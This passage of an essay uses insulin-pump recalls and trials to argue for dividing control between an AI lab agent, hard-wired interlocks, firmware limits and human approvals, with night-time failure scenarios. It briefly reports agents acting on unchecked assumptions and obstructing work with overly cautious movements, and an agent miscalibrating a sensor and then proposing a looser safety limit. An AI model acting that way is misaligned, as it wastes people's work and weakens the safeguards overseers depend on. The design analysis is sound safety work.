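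Ketoacidosis was rare. Seven of the eight cases occurred in the groups with automated systems, but those groups were larger, and eight cases are too few to tell whether the systems raised the risk. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, another review of trials, reports that investigators blamed such cases on failed infusion sets (the tubing and needle) or on people not using the device properly, rather than on the algorithm. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed people for a year after they started using the Omnipod 5. Their hospital visits for high glucose or ketoacidosis fell from 15 in the previous year to 6, but the study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

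In *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England*, 27 of 36 reported adverse events involved sensors, infusion sets or pumps, although the sensor category includes skin reactions. The physical parts seem to cause more problems than the dose calculations. None of these studies compares pumps with and without their own safeguards, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from keeping those safeguards separate.

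### How the pumps' safeguards failed

Recall notices are more informative about the safeguards, although they give injury counts but not how long people had used the pumps. One of the largest counts involves a safeguard that acted when nothing was wrong. *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries linked to a malfunction. The pump could detect a blockage that did not exist and suspend insulin until the user responded (Newsroom America, 2026), though nobody had died.

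Blockages take longer to detect when flow is slow. If the chip in the earlier example ran at 0.1 microlitres per second, its normal pressure would be only 0.15 bar, and after a blockage it would take 82 seconds to trip a switch set at 1.8 bar. The chip would be safe, but the experiment would have had no flow for more than a minute. A more sensitive detector would respond sooner but probably raise more false alarms. In most labs a false alarm wastes a night's work, but for someone who depends on insulin, stopping delivery is safe only for a while.

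An earlier Tandem system limited how long its safe state could last. Its Basal-IQ algorithm suspends insulin to prevent low glucose, but the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* states that delivery resumes after 120 minutes of suspension within any 150-minute window. A lab could similarly limit how long the supply of medium to cells stays paused, but a trip for pressure or heat still needs a manual reset.

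Each component that can stop a pump adds another way for it to stop unnecessarily. HCAM's *FDA Alert* describes a fault in the alarm speaker of the t:slim X2, another Tandem pump, that triggered an error and shut off insulin delivery, with 59 reported injuries.

A controller can also cause harm without sending a forbidden command. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* describes an insulin pump's phone app that kept crashing and restarting. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down, and people had reported 224 injuries by April 2024. Similarly, an agent that requested pressure readings thousands of times a second could delay a safety program's messages on the same network. A laboratory can limit how often the agent sends requests and give the safety program its own connection.

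The best evidence for separation comes from a software defect that made some Tandem insulin pumps miscalculate glucose trends after a gap in the sensor data. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), Tandem told customers to turn off the algorithm and keep using the pump, which would still deliver insulin at the rates they had programmed. A laboratory should likewise be able to disconnect its agent while the chip stays warm and the medium keeps flowing.

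Other faults were harder for the pumps to detect. According to a record on beudamed, one pump cannot directly detect an internal leak. Its alert responds instead to persistently high glucose and to the limits on automated delivery. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes a defect that could trigger an unexpected automatic dose. A maximum dose limit might not prevent this, because a dose can be within the limit and still be wrong at that moment.

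Engineers can also know about a hazard in general but miss it in a particular product. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1751-2026* covers three series of Medtronic pumps that deliver too much insulin when raised above the infusion site and too little when lowered below it. The FDA's 2022 rule for pumps that accept outside commands already required tests to cover this height difference. Height matters in a lab too, because a robot that moves an open bottle of water-based reagent to a shelf one metre higher raises the pressure at the chip by about 0.1 bar.

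Insulin algorithms are a precedent for giving each device its own limits and a fallback. They offer little guidance on an agent that rewrites the whole procedure, because they mainly control how much of one drug to deliver and when.

### Dividing authority in one laboratory

The worked example is an imaginary lab with two syringe pumps, a chip with eight valves, a heater, a pressure sensor, a spectrometer and a waste bottle. Pump 1 can draw up reagent A, a washing liquid or a cleaning liquid. Pump 2 can draw up reagent B or the washing liquid. Five valves control these connections, two let the pumps push liquid into a heated reaction channel, and the last lets the channel drain past the spectrometer into the waste bottle.

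Reagent B contains a protein from a patient's blood, and the lab has only 2 millilitres of it. If A and B mix at the wrong time, they form a harmless solid that ruins the run. Experiments run at up to 60 °C. The chip and tubing behave as in the earlier example. Nobody is in the building at night.

The choice of safeguard for each event depends mainly on how quickly harm follows, how often the rule changes, and whether someone has to judge how much a loss would matter.

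| Event | Main authority | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpressure | Hard-wired interlock | A pressure switch sits beside each pump, and either switch cuts power to both pumps and the heater at 1.8 bar | The chip can fail within seconds, and the agent's sensor may be wrong |
| Overheating | Hard-wired interlock | A cut-out with its own sensor and relay opens at 80 °C | No software command can open a stuck relay |
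| Reagent mixing | Software rule | The valve controller checks every command and requires a wash between A and B | The rule changes with the protocol, and a mistake ruins only a run |
| Full waste | Physical design | The waste bottle holds 1 litre, and the supply bottles hold 900 millilitres in total | The bottle cannot overflow if someone empties it at every refill |
| Lost communication | Firmware limit | After 10 seconds without a message, the device controllers stop the pumps, turn off the heater and open the waste valve | A computer that has lost contact cannot send a stop command |
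| Sample use | Human permission | A biologist approves up to 200 microlitres of B a day, and pump 2's controller keeps the count | No sensor can measure what the protein is worth |
| Changed protocol | Agent's discretion | Between runs, the agent may change the order, timing and flow rates within the other limits | Constant approvals would leave the lab idle, and the other limits contain most mistakes |
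| New reagent | Human permission | A chemist approves it and connects the bottle by hand | New chemistry can invalidate the cut-out's setting and the mixing rule |

The switches stop both pumps because pump 2 could otherwise push B backwards into pump 1's line. They also turn off the heater, since the liquid above it is no longer moving. The switches also need a firmware limit on flow, because pressure rises faster after a blockage when the flow rate is higher. At 2 microlitres per second, the pressure takes half a second to rise from 1.8 to 2 bar, which is ample time for a relay. At RoboChem-Flex's limit of 1 millilitre per minute, it would take 0.06 seconds, which leaves little time for a slow switch.

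The script that runs the experiment, not the agent, should send the messages that prevent a communication stop. An agent whose calls average seven seconds will sometimes take more than ten, and each reply that slow would end a run.

A software rule is enough for reagent mixing only because the solid is harmless. If A and B could explode or release a toxic gas, the lab should connect only one of them at a time. The same hazard can therefore need a different authority in the next campaign, so the chemist who approves a new reagent should also review that row of the table.

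Giving the agent discretion over the protocol is the most debatable choice. Bai and colleagues saw their agents act on unchecked assumptions and obstruct work with overly cautious movements, but also found that agents work too quickly for a person to inspect everything. A sensible compromise is to let the agent revise the protocol freely between runs but not during them. For their quantum-dot experiment, Bai and colleagues' system wrote a protocol of 236 commands for a liquid-handling robot, tested it in a simulator and stored a fingerprint of the reviewed file so that the gateway to the robot would reject any altered version. The imaginary lab could do the same and keep the valve checks running in case the simulation missed something.

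### A clog at night

A particle blocks the outlet while pump 1 is delivering 1 microlitre per second. The pressure reaches 1.8 bar after 1.5 seconds, and the switch cuts power to the pumps and the heater, making the chip safe before the agent responds.

The stretched tubing still holds 9 microlitres of liquid under pressure. The waste valve is open but blocked, and the agent might try to release the pressure by opening the valve to the wash bottle. The valve controller rejects that command because opening the valve would push reagent A into the bottle. The agent can mark the last measurement as invalid and send an alert, but it cannot reset the switch.

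The alert may not wake anyone. AONL (2025) relayed an FDA warning that some users of diabetes devices had not received or heard alerts on their phones, which may have contributed to serious harm, including death, in some cases. In this lab, a missed alert wastes the rest of the night and perhaps a little protein, but it does not damage the chip, because the chip's protection does not depend on the phone.

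### A plausible but wrong recalibration

Two days later, the agent suspects that its pressure sensor has drifted and decides to reset the zero. It stops the pump, leaves the waste valve open and waits 12 seconds. This seems long enough, but the stretched tubing takes time to drain through the narrow channel. The pressure t seconds after the pump stops is

P(t) = P₀e^(−t/RC)

where P₀ is the starting pressure, R the channel's resistance and C the volume the tubing stores per bar. With R at 1.5 bar·s/µL and C at 5 µL/bar, RC is 7.5 seconds. After 12 seconds, the pressure has fallen from 1.5 to 0.3 bar, and the agent records that as zero. It would have had to wait about 38 seconds for the pressure to fall below 0.01 bar.

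When the run resumes, the sensor reads 1.2 bar instead of 1.5. A lower pressure at the same setting can mean a pump is delivering too little, so the agent raises the flow by a fifth. The reading returns to 1.5 bar, but the true pressure is now 1.8 bar, and the switch stops the pumps. A limit that relied on the agent's own sensor would have acted too late, as in the earlier calibration example.

The remaining danger is that the person who reads the agent's report in the morning will raise the switch's setting without checking it. The agent will accurately report that the switch tripped at a reading of 1.5 bar, and it may suggest raising the setting. The person should first test both the switch and the sensor against a separate gauge, because the 0.3 bar disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one.

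A wrong reading can do far more harm when nothing independent checks it. The news site Mugglehead reports that falsely low readings from Abbott's glucose sensors contributed to seven deaths and more than 700 injuries worldwide. In the imaginary lab, nothing independent checks the spectrometer. If the agent took a cloudy window as its new baseline, no switch would trip, and the data would stay wrong until someone ran a reference experiment.

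### Permitted steps with a harmful result

The arrangement fails in the third scenario. On Monday, the cleaning bottle contains dilute bleach, which a chemist has approved. The agent cleans and rinses the chip every night, and the used bleach drains into the waste bottle. On Wednesday, the chemist replaces the bleach with an acid that removes mineral deposits better, after checking that the acid is compatible with A, B and the washing liquid. When the agent runs the usual cleaning cycle that night, the acid mixes with the bleach in the waste bottle and releases chlorine, a toxic gas.

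Nothing in the table prevents this. The pressure and temperature are normal, the waste bottle is half full, and communication is working. The agent has used no protein and has not changed the protocol. The mixing rule covers the reaction channel, where the two liquids never meet. The chemist approved the new liquid and connected it by hand, but compared it only with the liquids still connected to the pumps.

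The lab cannot count on the agent to notice the danger, because models have missed toxic gases in safety tests. The agent might have noticed in this case, since the logs list both liquids and the reaction between bleach and acid is well known.

One fix is for the software to treat the waste bottle as a reaction vessel, keeping a list of its contents and checking each new liquid against that list before adding it. Another is to put the bottle in a fume hood, which would carry the gas away from people. The hood is the more valuable fix because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the combination.

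Both repairs belong in the table, but neither would catch a different combination. For example, the acid might slowly weaken the bond between the chip's layers until the chip split at 1.7 bar, below the switch's setting. If someone thought to run periodic pressure tests on a spare chip that had gone through the same cleaning, the tests might reveal the weakening.

Checking every combination of liquids soon becomes impractical. If the lab uses 30 liquids in a year, they form 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three, before anyone considers order, temperature or how long the liquids stand. Software could check all the pairs against known chemical hazards, but data on groups of three are much scarcer. The fume hood is therefore worth having even if every known pair has passed.
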